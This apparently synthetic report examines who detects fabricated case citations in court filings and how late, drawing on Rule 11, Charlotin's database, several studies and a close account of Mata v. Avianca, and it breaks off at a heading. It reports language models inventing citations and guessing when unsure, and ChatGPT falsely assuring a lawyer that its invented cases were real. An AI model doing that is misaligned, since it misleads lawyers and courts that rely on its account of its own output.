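# Who detects fabricated case citations in court filings, and how late

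## How a case citation is checked before and after filing

A fabricated citation is a reference in a court filing to a decision that does not exist. Such citations were rare before late 2022, when the public gained access to chatbots that write fluent legal prose. Since then, judges have fined lawyers, struck their briefs and referred them to the bar for discipline. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that one public tracker now lists 2,203 court matters involving AI errors. A fabrication becomes known when someone looks for the decision and does not find it. That person may be an opposing lawyer, a judge's assistant or a judge on appeal, and may look days or many months after filing. Who finds it, and when, depends largely on the steps a filing goes through and on who has a reason to read the cases it cites.

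### What a citation contains

A case citation identifies a court decision and where to find it. In *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, 995 F.2d 348 (2d Cir. 1993), the parties' names come first. "F.2d" is the second series of the Federal Reporter, a set of volumes that prints decisions of the US federal appeal courts. The decision begins on page 348 of volume 995. The parentheses give the court (the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which sits in New York) and the year. Lawyers often add a pincite, the exact page of the passage they rely on. A decision that no printed reporter carries may instead have a database number, such as 2019 WL 1396975, where WL means Westlaw, a subscription research service.

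Courts in common-law countries need case citations because earlier decisions are a source of law. A trial judge must follow the decisions of the appeal court above and gives some weight to those of other courts, so a lawyer who wants a certain result tries to show that a court has already reached it on similar facts. Judges usually start their research from the two sides' briefs, and each side is expected to test what the other submits.

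A language model writes a citation by predicting likely text from patterns in its training data. The format is easy to imitate because it needs only two plausible surnames, a volume number in the right range, and a court that hears that kind of dispute. Unless the tool also searches a database, it does not check the citation against real decisions. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, points out that fictitious cases often carry the names of real courts and real judges, which makes them more believable.

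Training also encourages models to guess when they are unsure. Kalai and colleagues, as summarised by Demir, argue that accuracy-style scoring rewards this. Demir found such guessing in an experiment where six text-generating models read passages from court opinions and chose, from a list, the holding (the legal ruling that decides a case) for which the opinion had cited another decision. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, the right holding was missing and the correct answer was "none of these", but the models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. Because the test was multiple-choice, it measures reluctance to abstain and provides little evidence of how often a drafted brief contains a fabrication.

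*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight successive default models of free ChatGPT with 92 drafting requests and looked up the more than 8,000 citations they produced. About a quarter were false with the GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% with the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, and 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have about a 22% chance of containing at least one false citation at the lowest rate and a 74% chance at the latest rate. Errors probably cluster, which would make the true chances smaller, but even the lowest rate is far too high for a lawyer to skip checking. Answers from specialist tools also need checking, because in an evaluation that Demir cites, commercial legal research products that draw on real databases gave false or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of queries.

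### Four kinds of false citation

The simplest kind of fabricated citation is to a case that doesn't exist. Liu and colleagues describe a Nevada lawsuit in which a litigant without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no decision.

A real citation can also appear under the wrong case name. Liu and colleagues give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", where the volume and page are those of *Malcolm v. National Gypsum*. A checker who looks up the volume and page will find a genuine decision, and will notice the mismatch only by comparing the names. A mismatch does not prove fabrication, though. The same researchers found typing errors in briefs written before chatbots were in use, including one where a lawyer cited volume 216 instead of volume 276.

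An invented quotation is attributed to a real, correctly cited case, but its words appear nowhere in the decision. One plaintiff in Colorado attributed a sentence about courts' power to punish bad-faith conduct to *Chambers v. NASCO*, a well-known Supreme Court case on that subject, but the decision does not contain the sentence.

The misstated holding, where a real decision does not support the point it is cited for, is the hardest error to catch. In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a defence lawyer cited a 2007 Pennsylvania ruling for what a plaintiff must show about defamatory words, but the ruling does not address that question. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) makes the general point that a real source can be cited for a proposition it does not justify. A dissent, for instance, does not carry the authority of the court's own ruling. The problem is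 common. Demir reports that 933 of the matters on the public tracker involve a real authority cited for something it does not support.

A database search of about a minute shows whether a cited case exists and, if the checker reads the names, whether the case name is wrong. As Liu, Stammbach and Henderson explain in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, checking a quotation or a holding requires the decision itself. A word search of the text will usually settle whether a quotation is accurate. Checking a holding requires careful reading, and two competent lawyers may disagree about how broadly a case applies. A full cite-check confirms that every authority in the filing exists, is quoted correctly, and supports the point it is cited for.

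The quick search can return nothing even when a case is real. In Liu and colleagues' test for automatic checkers, 132 correct citations returned nothing from CourtListener, a large free database of US opinions. One AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrongly flagged 65.9% of them as false, while GPT-5, which more often searched elsewhere, flagged 25.0%. A person with only free sources has the same problem. A careful checker therefore tries a second database, possibly a paid one, before accusing anyone. Canadian courts can expect more of litigants because a free national database holds most decisions.

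### Who could check, from draft to appeal

Many people handle a motion, which is a written request that the judge order something. The drafter comes first and has the best chance of catching a fabricated citation, since only the drafter knows which passages came from a chatbot. But drafters use chatbots to save time, and lawyers have told courts that they lacked the time to check. A check done before the last rewrite will also miss any citations the chatbot alters during it. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research*, which Rodriguez recounts, a lawyer used ChatGPT to make his writing more persuasive and did not check the citations after the program had altered them.

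The next person who can check the citations is the lawyer who signs, often someone more senior than the drafter. The signer risks a penalty and a public reprimand, and a Second Circuit decision, *Park v. Kim*, requires the signer to read the authorities and so confirm that they exist. But rereading every case repeats the drafter's work, and a senior lawyer may assume that a trusted colleague has already done it. When the filing lawyer then submits the paper, normally nobody checks the law. The federal rules require the court's filing office to accept even an unsigned paper, leaving the defect to be corrected later.

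Opposing counsel has the strongest reason to check a citation, because an invented case discredits the whole motion and a lawyer who must answer an authority wants to read it. But the client pays for the search. Rodriguez reports that in *ByoPlanet International v. Johansson* a court put the defendants' fees and costs of responding to filings with fabricated citations, across four related cases, at $85,567.75. Courts sometimes make the offender pay, but the opponent cannot count on it. If the motion looks weak on other grounds, it is cheaper to answer the argument and leave the citation unchecked. If nobody opposes the motion, there is no opposing counsel to check its citations.

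The filing lawyer can usually file a reply brief, which gives them a second chance to check their citations, this time with the opponent's objections in hand. The lawyer can correct a fabricated citation at this point, though embarrassment and the wish to win discourage it. A fabricated citation that first appears in the reply is more dangerous, because in most federal courts the opponent needs permission to respond again.

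The papers then go to chambers, the judge's office, where a law clerk, typically a recent law graduate, studies the briefs and often drafts the ruling. Both clerk and judge want a ruling that will survive appeal, so they have reason to catch fabricated citations, but the number of cases makes this difficult. About 633,000 federal civil cases were pending in 2025. In *Ferris v. Amazon.com Services*, a judge in Mississippi described a "creation-response imbalance" in which one side makes a false brief at the click of a button, while the opponent and the court must work through it case by case. When filers don't verify their citations, the work falls to opponents, clerks and judges, and Liu and colleagues found in the rulings they collected that courts consider these groups badly placed to do it.

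Some judges also ask the winning side for a proposed order, a draft ruling for the judge to sign. If the judge's chambers does not look up the cases cited in that draft, a false citation can become part of the court's own decision. After that, new readers are likely to see it only on appeal. Appeal judges have good reason to check citations, because lower courts will follow what they write. But they see only the disputes that someone pays to bring, and mostly only the points the parties argue.

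### Rule 11 and its two routes to a sanction

In US federal trial courts, the main rule on careless filings is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which the U.S. Code (2022) prints with the notes of the committee that drafted it. A lawyer, or a party without one, must sign every motion. By presenting it, that person certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing the law. The certification also covers later advocacy, so a lawyer who defends a false citation in a reply makes it again. The committee says the signer cannot delegate this responsibility, and a law firm normally shares liability for its lawyers. The December 2025 amendments listed by U.S. Courts did not change Rule 11. Many states have a similar rule, such as Tennessee Courts' *Rule 11.02*.

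A judge who suspects a violation can issue an order to show cause, which requires the lawyer to explain why their conduct does not deserve a sanction. Withdrawing the filing at that point no longer guarantees that the lawyer will avoid a sanction, though the judge should take it into account. Any money penalty goes to the court, not to the opponent. According to Rodriguez, most federal proceedings over AI fabrications have begun this way, but an opponent may still have noticed the fabrication first and alerted the judge in a brief. An order does not always end in a sanction. The Second Circuit requires proof of bad faith when the court acts on its own initiative, so in *United States v. Cohen* a judge declined to sanction a lawyer who had cited three fictitious cases in the belief that another lawyer had found them.

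The other route is a sanctions motion by the opponent, which can lead to an award of legal fees. Under the safe harbor, the opponent must first serve the motion on the filing lawyer, who then has 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper. If the lawyer does so, the opponent may not file the motion. The drafting committee expected the opponent to call or write to the lawyer even before serving the motion. The safe harbor restricts only the sanctions motion, so an opponent can still report a false citation in an ordinary brief. It can, however, delay when the court learns of the citation.

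### Three intervals

"How late" can refer to any of three intervals, all starting on the day the first paper with the false citation reaches the court. The detection lag runs from filing to first notice, when someone is first known to have realised that the citation is false. The second interval runs from filing to when someone tells the court. The third runs from filing to the ruling, a court's decision on what to do about the false citation. In the following invented example, a company's lawyers ask a court to exclude an expert witness and cite one nonexistent case.

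| Date | Event | Days from filing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 February 2025 | An associate drafts the motion with a chatbot | – |
| 3 March | A partner signs and files it | 0 |
| 12 March | An opposing lawyer searches for the case and finds nothing in two databases | 9 |
| 17 March | The opposition brief tells the court | 14 |
| 24 March | The reply defends the citation | 21 |
| 7 April | The judge issues an order to show cause | 35 |
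| 21 April | The partner admits that nobody looked the case up | 49 |
| 12 May | The judge fines the partner | 70 |

The detection lag is 9 days, the court learns of the problem 14 days after filing, and it rules after 70 days. If the opponent had missed the problem and a law clerk had found it on 7 April, detection and the court's learning of it would have happened on the same day, 35 days after filing.

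Real court files seldom record a detection like the one on 12 March, because it happens in a private office. The earliest dated trace is usually the letter or brief that raises the problem, so a lag calculated from that date is an upper limit. An outsider reading this file would calculate a lag of 14 days, when the actual lag was 9. The date on which the judge decides the motion also matters. If the judge had relied on the nonexistent case to exclude the witness on 10 March, the detection would have come two days too late to prevent that ruling.

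## What the public record of sanctioned filings shows about detectors

Most research on fabricated citations starts from a list that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps on his website, because reading court files one by one is slow. The list shows who filed the false citations, in which courts, and what happened afterwards, but it has no column for who noticed them.

### What Charlotin's database records

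Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision when a court or tribunal addresses the use of AI "in more than a passing reference" and finds, or at least implies, that a party relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation is not enough. Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions where AI use remained unconfirmed, which he calls a judgment call. One early entry, about a self-represented litigant in Manchester in May 2023, is based on a report in the Law Society Gazette, and Charlotin is unsure whether there was a formal decision.

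The list contains some cases without a fabricated citation. In a Brazilian election case from April 2023, for example, the court fined a lawyer over a submission that came with a fable co-written with ChatGPT. The list also omits false citations that nobody connects with AI. That connection is often an inference. In October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 US entries involving a lawyer, and in 321 of them the AI tool is recorded only as "Implied".

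Each row gives the case name, court, date, type of party, AI tool, kind of error, outcome and any money penalty. It also has space for free-text details and a report from PelAIkan, a citation checker that Charlotin built. According to Vaquill, the downloadable version also includes the area of law and whether the court imposed a professional sanction. Neither list of fields includes who detected the error. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) notes that the date is that of the ruling. There is no column for the filing date, so calculating a detection lag requires going back to the court file.

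The free text sometimes identifies who challenged the citations. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case, records that opposing counsel and the court both did. But most rows have no free text. Of the 50 newest entries in a January 2026 copy of Charlotin's list, seven carry a comment, and only two of those comments identify who looked for the cases. In *Suday v. Suday*, a Texas appeal court could find almost none of the cases cited in a supplemental brief. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the judge warned a self-represented litigant without establishing whether the brief contained any fabrications, and an outsider using the software PelAIkan then identified at least two. Some rows credit a named "source", but this appears to be whoever sent Charlotin the decision.

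### How many cases, and whose

The list had 149 cases in early June 2025, when eDiscovery Today counted 39 additions in the previous month. It had 912 in January 2026, 1,455 in mid-May and 2,184 on 10 October. Demir cites a tracker that appears to be a slightly later copy of the list. It has 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from 2026.

Of the 2,184 cases, 1,492 come from the United States and 692 from dozens of other countries, including Israel, Australia, Chile and the United Kingdom. By Vaquill's count, 885 of the US cases involve a self-represented litigant, 587 involve a lawyer, and about 20 involve others, such as experts, judges and prosecutors. In most US cases, then, the filer had no lawyer to check the chatbot's citations, so the opponent and the court were the only people likely to catch the error.

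The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026. Bloomberg Law's *More AI-Using Litigants Getting Caught Hallucinating* (2025), a separate analysis of court opinions and orders, found a sevenfold increase during 2025 in lawyers and self-represented litigants caught misusing AI. Both series count people who were caught, so they would rise if opponents and judges looked harder, as they have had good reason to do since *Mata*, even if the number of fabrications stayed the same. More lawyers also use chatbots now than in 2023, and the counts don't show how much of the rise comes from each cause.

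Many of these filings drew no penalty. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 lawyer entries and a dollar figure above $1 in 158, with a median of $3,000. Among the 50 entries from January 2026, which cover all types of filer, 20 ended in only a warning and nine list no outcome.

### Studies built on the same list

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn of Stanford used Charlotin's data to find out which lawyers get into trouble. On 9 October 2025 she downloaded the US entries and kept those involving lawyers or paralegals. She then removed a duplicate and two cases that turned out to involve self-represented litigants, which left 114 cases. She read the court orders to find the firm behind each filing, and checked the docket (the court's list of everything filed in a case) when an order did not name the firm.

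Some of the 114 cases involved more than one firm, so she counted 129 firms, including two government offices. Solo practices made up 50.4% of the 129 and firms of 2 to 25 lawyers another 39.5%. Her finding that 90% were solo or small is therefore a share of firms, not cases. Eleven firms had more than 25 lawyers, including two with more than 1,000.

The figures do not establish that small firms are more careless. Pfefferkorn describes the profession as dominated by small and solo practices, and she had no count of all filings by firm size to compare with. Small firms' share could also be higher because a solo lawyer has no colleague to reread a brief, or because a large firm may be better at settling an embarrassing mistake with the other side before a judge writes about it, which would keep it off the list.

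The filing lawyer acted for the plaintiff in 64 of the 114 cases and for the defendant in 35, so the opponent who could have noticed the errors was more often a defendant. Pfefferkorn attributes their discovery only to "either opposing counsel and/or the court's own investigation". She had the orders and could have recorded who found the errors in each case, as she recorded the firm, though some orders would have left this unclear.

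Liu and colleagues compiled more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations from their own research and other public datasets. Because they included Charlotin's cases, their total does not independently confirm his. They also count filings, while he counts cases, and one case can produce many filings. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research*, the lawyer who had used ChatGPT to polish his prose put false citations into eleven filings.

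### Who began the proceedings, and who noticed

In a published table, Rodriguez lists 50 federal rulings between June 2023 and November 2025 on whether a lawyer's false citations or other invented content broke Rule 11. He leaves out pending matters, self-represented litigants and cases that ended with a warning. The "Procedural Posture" column records how each matter came up for decision. It reads "On OSC", meaning an order to show cause, in 48 rows and "On Court's Initiative" in the other two. Because the column doesn't record who noticed the fabrication, it doesn't show that judges catch practically everything and opponents practically nothing.

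The column records who began the sanctions proceedings, not who detected the fabricated citations. *Mata* appears as "On OSC" (order to show cause) even though the airline's lawyers had already told the judge that they could not find the cases.

*Jakes v. Youngblood*, the defamation case in which a defence lawyer misstated a Pennsylvania ruling, looks similar. The defence filed its brief on 5 May 2025. On 27 May the plaintiff filed an opposition, which Liu and colleagues cite as an example of false citations shifting the work of checking onto others. The court issued its order on 26 June. The plaintiff had apparently complained a month before the court acted, but Rodriguez's table lists the case as "On OSC".

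Rule 11 makes this pattern likely. When an opponent reports a fabricated citation in a brief and the judge then issues an order to show cause, Rodriguez's table lists the court as the detector, even though the opponent found the fabrication. If the opponent instead serves a sanctions motion and the filing lawyer withdraws the paper within the safe harbor period, the court has no motion to decide and usually issues no ruling, so the opponent's detection is usually missing from the table.

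Rodriguez wants to abolish the safe harbor for AI fabrications partly for this reason. He compares the 21-day period to a gag order, and imagines a lawyer who has caught her opponent citing nonexistent cases but cannot tell the judge. He concedes that she could raise the matter in her brief, though she would lose her best chance of recovering her costs. That weakens the comparison, but he is right about the money, because the rule authorises legal fees only when a party has made a successful motion.

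Some judges award fees to the opponent even when the court began the sanctions proceeding. Rodriguez lists ten cases where the opponent received fees or costs, and his table classifies all ten as begun by the court. In one of them, *Seither & Cherry v. Oakland Automation*, the judge acknowledged that a penalty normally goes to the court but preferred that the money go to the party most directly injured. A fee award is also poor evidence of who noticed the fabrication. An award like the one in *ByoPlanet* covers all time spent responding to the filings with fabricated citations, and an opponent can spend hours answering an argument before discovering that the case cited for it is invented.

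### Published counts of detectors

No known published count sorts cases by whether the opponent, the court or the filing lawyer detected the fabrication. The closest is a search by Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, of US decisions between 30 June and 1 August. It identified 22 in which "courts or opposing parties" had found nonexistent cases, but the company's account does not separate the two groups. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* says that opposing counsel often point out the false cases and that judges sometimes discover them. That ranking fits the opponent's stronger motive to check, but it is a reporter's impression, unsupported by numbers.

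The notices that commercial research services attach to these decisions don't cover how the error came to light either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes the notices in detail. Westlaw warns that a decision discusses unverified citations, probably generated by AI tools that a party or its lawyer used. Lexis plans to tell users what is wrong with each suspect citation, such as a fictional case or quotation.

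Individual accounts at least confirm that all three kinds of detector exist. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a foreclosure appeal in which the plaintiff's lawyer found six nonexistent cases in the defendant's opening brief. The defendant's lawyer blamed formatting errors, then admitted "a serious error" in a reply that contained more fictitious cases. The total for the appeal reached 23.

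In other cases, courts seem to have noticed the false citations first. According to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*, the court discovered them in *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, where about half the cases in the brief either did not exist or had other faults. In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*, a Texas judge told all the parties to be more diligent about flagging such errors. The judge would have had little reason to write that if the opponent had already reported them, so the court probably noticed first.

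Lawyers also find fabrications in their own filings, and may not disclose them. In *People v. Crabill*, a Colorado disciplinary case that Vaquill summarises, the lawyer realised before a hearing that something was wrong, did not tell the judge, and blamed an intern who had not caused the problem. He was suspended for one year and one day, of which he had to serve 90 days. The detection lag in his case ended when he noticed the problem, before the court learned of it.

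A handful of accounts like these isn't enough to estimate a percentage, because writers pick cases that make good stories. For a proper count, researchers would define a set of rulings and read the whole docket for each, including the opponent's briefs and letters. They would record the earliest dated sign that anyone knew a citation was false. They would have to mark many cases "unknown", and crediting the court with detection in those cases by default would repeat an error that is easy to make when reading Rodriguez's table.

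### Why law clerks hardly appear

Accounts of detection by a court almost never mention an individual. Judges write that "the court" could not locate a case or that "the court" reviewed the citations. A law clerk may well have searched Westlaw for the citation and found nothing, but the judge issues the opinion in the judge's own name, and clerks have a duty to keep work inside chambers confidential. Clerks also don't file letters on the docket, as opposing lawyers do.

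"The court" can mean the judge, a clerk, a staff attorney who works for several judges, or a court librarian. It can also mean a court that checked a citation only after the opponent complained about it. The verb "find" adds to the confusion. When a judge "finds" that a case does not exist, the judge has usually decided a question of fact, and someone else may have exposed the citation weeks earlier. Charlotin uses the verb in this sense when he requires that a court has "found" reliance on invented material.

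Indirect evidence suggests that court staff do much of the work of detecting fabricated citations. In *Benjamin v. Costco*, which Rodriguez quotes, a magistrate judge in New York called the review of fictitious cases a "waste of the Court's resources" because it had turned a routine procedural matter into research on lawyers' misuse of AI. In May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules to require verification in filings that the cited authorities exist, which UNC Law Library takes as a sign of how heavy the burden on court staff has become. No direct account by a clerk, or count of what clerks catch, has surfaced. Even a published tally that separated fabrications caught by opponents from those caught by "the court" would not show how many clerks caught.

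### How a case gets into the record

A fabricated citation reaches Charlotin's list only after someone notices it, the court learns of it, the judge writes about it at some length and connects it with AI, and Charlotin or one of his correspondents comes across the decision. A writer for the UNC Law Library calls it "somewhat chilling" that the visible cases are only those where someone got caught and a court reported it.

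The last step alone loses a fair number of cases. UNC Law Library compared three collections in early June 2026:

| Collection | US cases | Federal | State or territorial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charlotin | 1,058 | about 720 | about 340 |
| Lexis | 889 | 673 | 216 |
| Westlaw | 797 | 645 | 152 |

The collections use different criteria, so their counts should differ somewhat. But Westlaw's count is about 90% of Charlotin's for federal courts and less than half of his for state courts. The most likely reason is that many state trial court rulings never enter the commercial databases. Charlotin probably misses some of those rulings too, because he depends partly on what readers send him.

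More cases drop out earlier, when the people involved settle the matter themselves. An opponent can phone the filing lawyer, who apologises and files a corrected brief. A partner may find the invented case the morning after filing and replace it in what is labelled a clerical correction. Such repairs normally leave no court decision, so they become visible only when they go wrong. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case that Vaquill summarises, lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that relied on them. The court called this a cover-up, and the case now has the largest monetary figure of any US lawyer entry, $110,204.38. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, lawyers filed a motion to correct their brief without disclosing that they had used AI. The federal appeal court for the western states fined them $2,500 each and suspended them from practice before it for six months, and said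 the penalty might have been lighter if they had been candid in the motion.

The public record probably overstates the courts' share of detections. Private repair is more likely to keep detections by opponents and filing lawyers out of the record than detections by courts, because a court that detects a fabrication also decides whether to publish the fact. The size of the overstatement is hard to say because courts can also leave detections unreported. A busy judge who cannot find a case may ignore it and rule on the remaining arguments, or may mention it in a footnote too brief to meet Charlotin's test. A clerk who cannot find a cited case can leave it out of the draft ruling, and the lawyer who filed it may never learn that anyone checked.

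## Mata v. Avianca: the opponent could not find the cases

On 27 August 2019, a metal serving cart struck Roberto Mata's knee on an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York, according to his lawsuit. He sued in New York state court in July 2020, while the airline was in bankruptcy. He dropped that suit by agreement and filed again on 2 February 2022. Avianca moved the second suit to federal court and asked Judge P. Kevin Castel to dismiss it as too late. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, gives an injured passenger two years to sue, and Mata had missed that limit by about five months.

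Mata's lawyers argued that New York's three-year limit applied instead, or that Avianca's bankruptcy had tolled (paused) the treaty's limit. Steven Schwartz, of the small Manhattan firm Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, researched and wrote the opposition brief. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed it because Schwartz was not admitted to practice in that federal court.

On the bankruptcy point, LoDuca's *Affirmation in Opposition* (2023) relies mainly on "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", 925 F.3d 1339, supposedly a 2019 ruling by the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. It quotes Varghese at length, then quotes "Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines", a decision the Varghese court supposedly relied on. Neither decision exists, although the Supreme Court did decide a case called Zicherman in 1996, on a different question. To show that state courts can hear such claims, the brief describes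 five more airline cases, four of them invented.

### From the brief to the fine

The dates below come mainly from Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023).

| Date in 2023 | Event | Days from filing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 January | Avianca moves to dismiss | – |
| 1 March | LoDuca files the brief with the invented cases | 0 |
| 15 March | Avianca's reply tells the court that its lawyers cannot find most of the cases | 14 |
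| 11 and 12 April | Castel orders LoDuca to produce nine of the decisions | 41 and 42 |
| 25 April | LoDuca files eight, six of them invented, and reports that he cannot find the ninth | 55 |
| 4 May | Castel orders LoDuca to show cause | 64 |
| 25 May | Schwartz admits that the six came from ChatGPT | 85 |
| 26 May | Castel extends the order to Schwartz and the firm | 86 |
| 8 June | Both lawyers testify at a hearing | 99 |
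| 22 June | Castel sanctions both lawyers and the firm | 113 |

The detection lag was at most 14 days, because Avianca's lawyers must have searched for the cases between the filing on 1 March and their reply on 15 March. They told the court in that reply that they could not find the cases, so the second interval, from filing to the court being told, is exactly 14 days. The third, from filing to ruling, is 113 days.

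The filing lawyers took 85 days to name the source of the cases, 71 days after their opponent had challenged them. Part of the delay was an extension that LoDuca obtained by falsely telling Castel that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. Schwartz later swore that he realised his mistake when he read the order of 4 May, so by his own account he waited three weeks to tell the court.

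Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. He also made them write to Mata and to each real judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He awarded no legal fees because Avianca had not asked for any. Castel wrote that the record would "look quite different" if the lawyers had admitted what they had done soon after the March reply or the April orders.

### Why answering the brief exposed it

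Avianca's motion depended on whether anything had stopped the two-year time limit for suing from running, and the other side had just cited an appeal court ruling that apparently held that bankruptcy did. Looking up that ruling was the first step in writing the reply, whether or not Avianca's lawyers suspected anything, because they needed its text to show that its facts were different or that later courts had rejected it.

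In a cautious five-page reply, Avianca's lawyers wrote that they had "been unable to locate most of the case law cited", and that the few cases they could find did not support the points for which Mata's lawyers had cited them. They never called the missing cases fabricated. But they wrote that Mata had cited no "existing authority" on the bankruptcy point, and they put the names of seven decisions in quotation marks. Castel took this as a way to distinguish them from real decisions. The caution made sense because a failed search can have an innocent explanation, but it also made it possible for Schwartz to suppose that the cases were merely hard to find.

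Avianca's lawyers were also right to complain about the cases that did exist. Castel found that only one of the real authorities in the brief fully supported the point for which Mata's lawyers had cited it, and one other did in part. So besides searching for the cited cases, Avianca's lawyers had read the ones they could find and caught misstated holdings.

The fabrication was easy to catch because the main argument relied on the invented cases, there were several of them, and Avianca, which had made the motion, was writing a reply anyway. The airline's lawyers would have had much less reason to check a single invented case in a long list of real ones, cited on an undisputed point. Fourteen days is probably near the fast end for detection by an opponent.

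### How the court confirmed it

After the reply came in, Castel ran his own search and could not find several of the cases either. He ordered LoDuca to file copies, without declaring the cases false, and warned that he would dismiss the suit if LoDuca did not. The order made the people who had cited the cases responsible for producing them, and a lawyer who has read a case can produce a copy in minutes.

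Mata's lawyers filed excerpts of the cases on 25 April. According to Schwartz's later declaration, Avianca's lawyers then wrote to the court that they still could not find the cases. Castel's *Order to Show Cause* (2023) describes how he checked each part of the Varghese citation. The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit told him that no party named Varghese had been in a case there since its electronic records began in 2010, and that the docket number on the excerpt belonged to an immigrant's case against the Attorney General. Neither Westlaw nor Lexis had the decision, and the page cited for it was part of a different court's ruling. Four of the cases cited in the excerpt did not appear to exist either, and their citations led to other cases.

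In his June opinion, Castel also examined the text of the fake decisions. He called the legal analysis in "Varghese" "gibberish". The excerpt opens with a woman suing over a man's death, then turns to a different Varghese who lost his seat on an overbooked flight, and one of the three judges listed sits on another circuit. A lawyer who read the first page with any care would have seen that something was wrong. "Petersen v. Iran Air" confuses the District of Columbia with Washington state and cites itself as precedent.

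Castel wrote in the order to show cause that opposing counsel had called the problem to the court's attention. His chambers would probably have caught it without the tip, since somebody deciding the motion would have wanted to read Varghese, but there is no evidence to confirm this. Techdirt's *The Sanctions Hearing For ChatGPT Using Lawyers… Did Not Go Well* reports that Avianca's lawyers were still asking for a dismissal at the June hearing, so no ruling on the motion had yet relied on an invented case.

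### The drafter took ChatGPT for a search engine

Schwartz had practised for about thirty years, almost entirely in New York's state courts and before its workers' compensation board, and he knew little about bankruptcy or air-travel treaties. His firm paid for Fastcase, a cheaper rival of Westlaw and Lexis, but he couldn't search federal cases on it when he tried. Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger (2023) explained in their *Memorandum of Law* for Schwartz and the firm that a billing error had switched off that part of the subscription, though some federal cases would still open.

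Schwartz had heard of ChatGPT from his college-aged children and from articles. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing "Replete with Citations"* reproduces his declaration, in which he swore that he took it for "a highly sophisticated search engine" and queried it as he would any legal database. The chat log, which he gave to the court, supports only part of this account. His first prompt told ChatGPT to argue that a defendant's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. The answer supported that position but cited no cases. He then asked for case law in support, for specific holdings, and for "more cases", and ChatGPT supplied invented ones each time. A database search for a ruling that does not exist returns an empty list, but Schwartz was asking a text generator for one side's authorities, and it had no equivalent of that result.

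Schwartz also asked ChatGPT for the opinions. It responded "Certainly!" and produced text labeled a "brief excerpt", with a case name, a court and legal analysis. The Varghese excerpt, as Maulsby and colleagues quote it, gives 2009 as the year of the decision, but the brief gives 2019. Schwartz quoted from the excerpts and never had the full text of any of these decisions.

At some point Schwartz looked for Varghese elsewhere. Castel asked him at the hearing what he had found, and he answered, "I couldn't find it." Castel could not tell from the testimony whether this search came before the March brief or only before the April affidavit. If it came before the brief, Schwartz ran the search that should have stopped the filing and misread the result. He explained that the case might be unpublished, on appeal, or difficult to get. That would make sense to someone who believed ChatGPT could only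 retrieve cases, because a case missing from Fastcase would then be a gap in Fastcase, and Schwartz knew that his Fastcase had gaps. But "F.3d" refers to a series of printed volumes, so a case with that citation cannot be unpublished. When Castel pressed him on this, Schwartz said he had thought the abbreviation meant "federal district, third department", but Castel did not believe him.

### Asking ChatGPT whether its own case was real

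Schwartz asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case", and it said yes. When he asked whether the other cases were fake, it said that they were real and that he could find them on Westlaw and LexisNexis.

The screenshots of Schwartz asking ChatGPT whether Varghese was real carry no date, so the timing is less certain than most retellings suggest. In his *Affidavit* (2023), filed on 25 May, he wrote that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", and attached the exchange as proof. A reader would assume that he had asked before filing something and had believed the answer. But on 6 June he swore that the order of 4 May had given him doubts, that he asked because he already "highly suspected" Varghese was not real, and that the false assurance confirmed his suspicion. Castel did not settle the date, and counted the "shifting and contradictory explanations" as evidence of bad faith.

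Schwartz made the same mistake in April, and his conduct then is better documented. By then his opponent had written that the cases could not be found, and he understood from the court's orders that Castel had looked for them too. He printed two of the decisions from Fastcase. He went back to ChatGPT for copies of six others, and LoDuca filed those copies. The cases he could not find on Fastcase were the invented ones, but he attributed their absence to the limits of his subscription.

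A second question to the same chatbot is not a second source. ChatGPT in early 2023 produced its assurance in the same way as it had produced the citation, without looking anything up. An answer of "yes" therefore adds almost nothing to what the lawyer already had. A request for the opinion is more dangerous than the yes-or-no question, since the output looks like evidence: the Varghese excerpt had a docket number and three named judges. A useful check has to be able to fail when the case is false, so it has to go through something that holds the actual decisions. Schwartz had access to one. He admitted at the hearing, according to the reporter's notes that Techdirt quotes, that he could have used LexisNexis at the local bar association and had never signed on. He swore in his declaration that going there "did not occur to me at the time". (Checking one AI tool's output with other AI tools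 raises a different problem, which came up in the later case *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*.)

### The signer read for grammar

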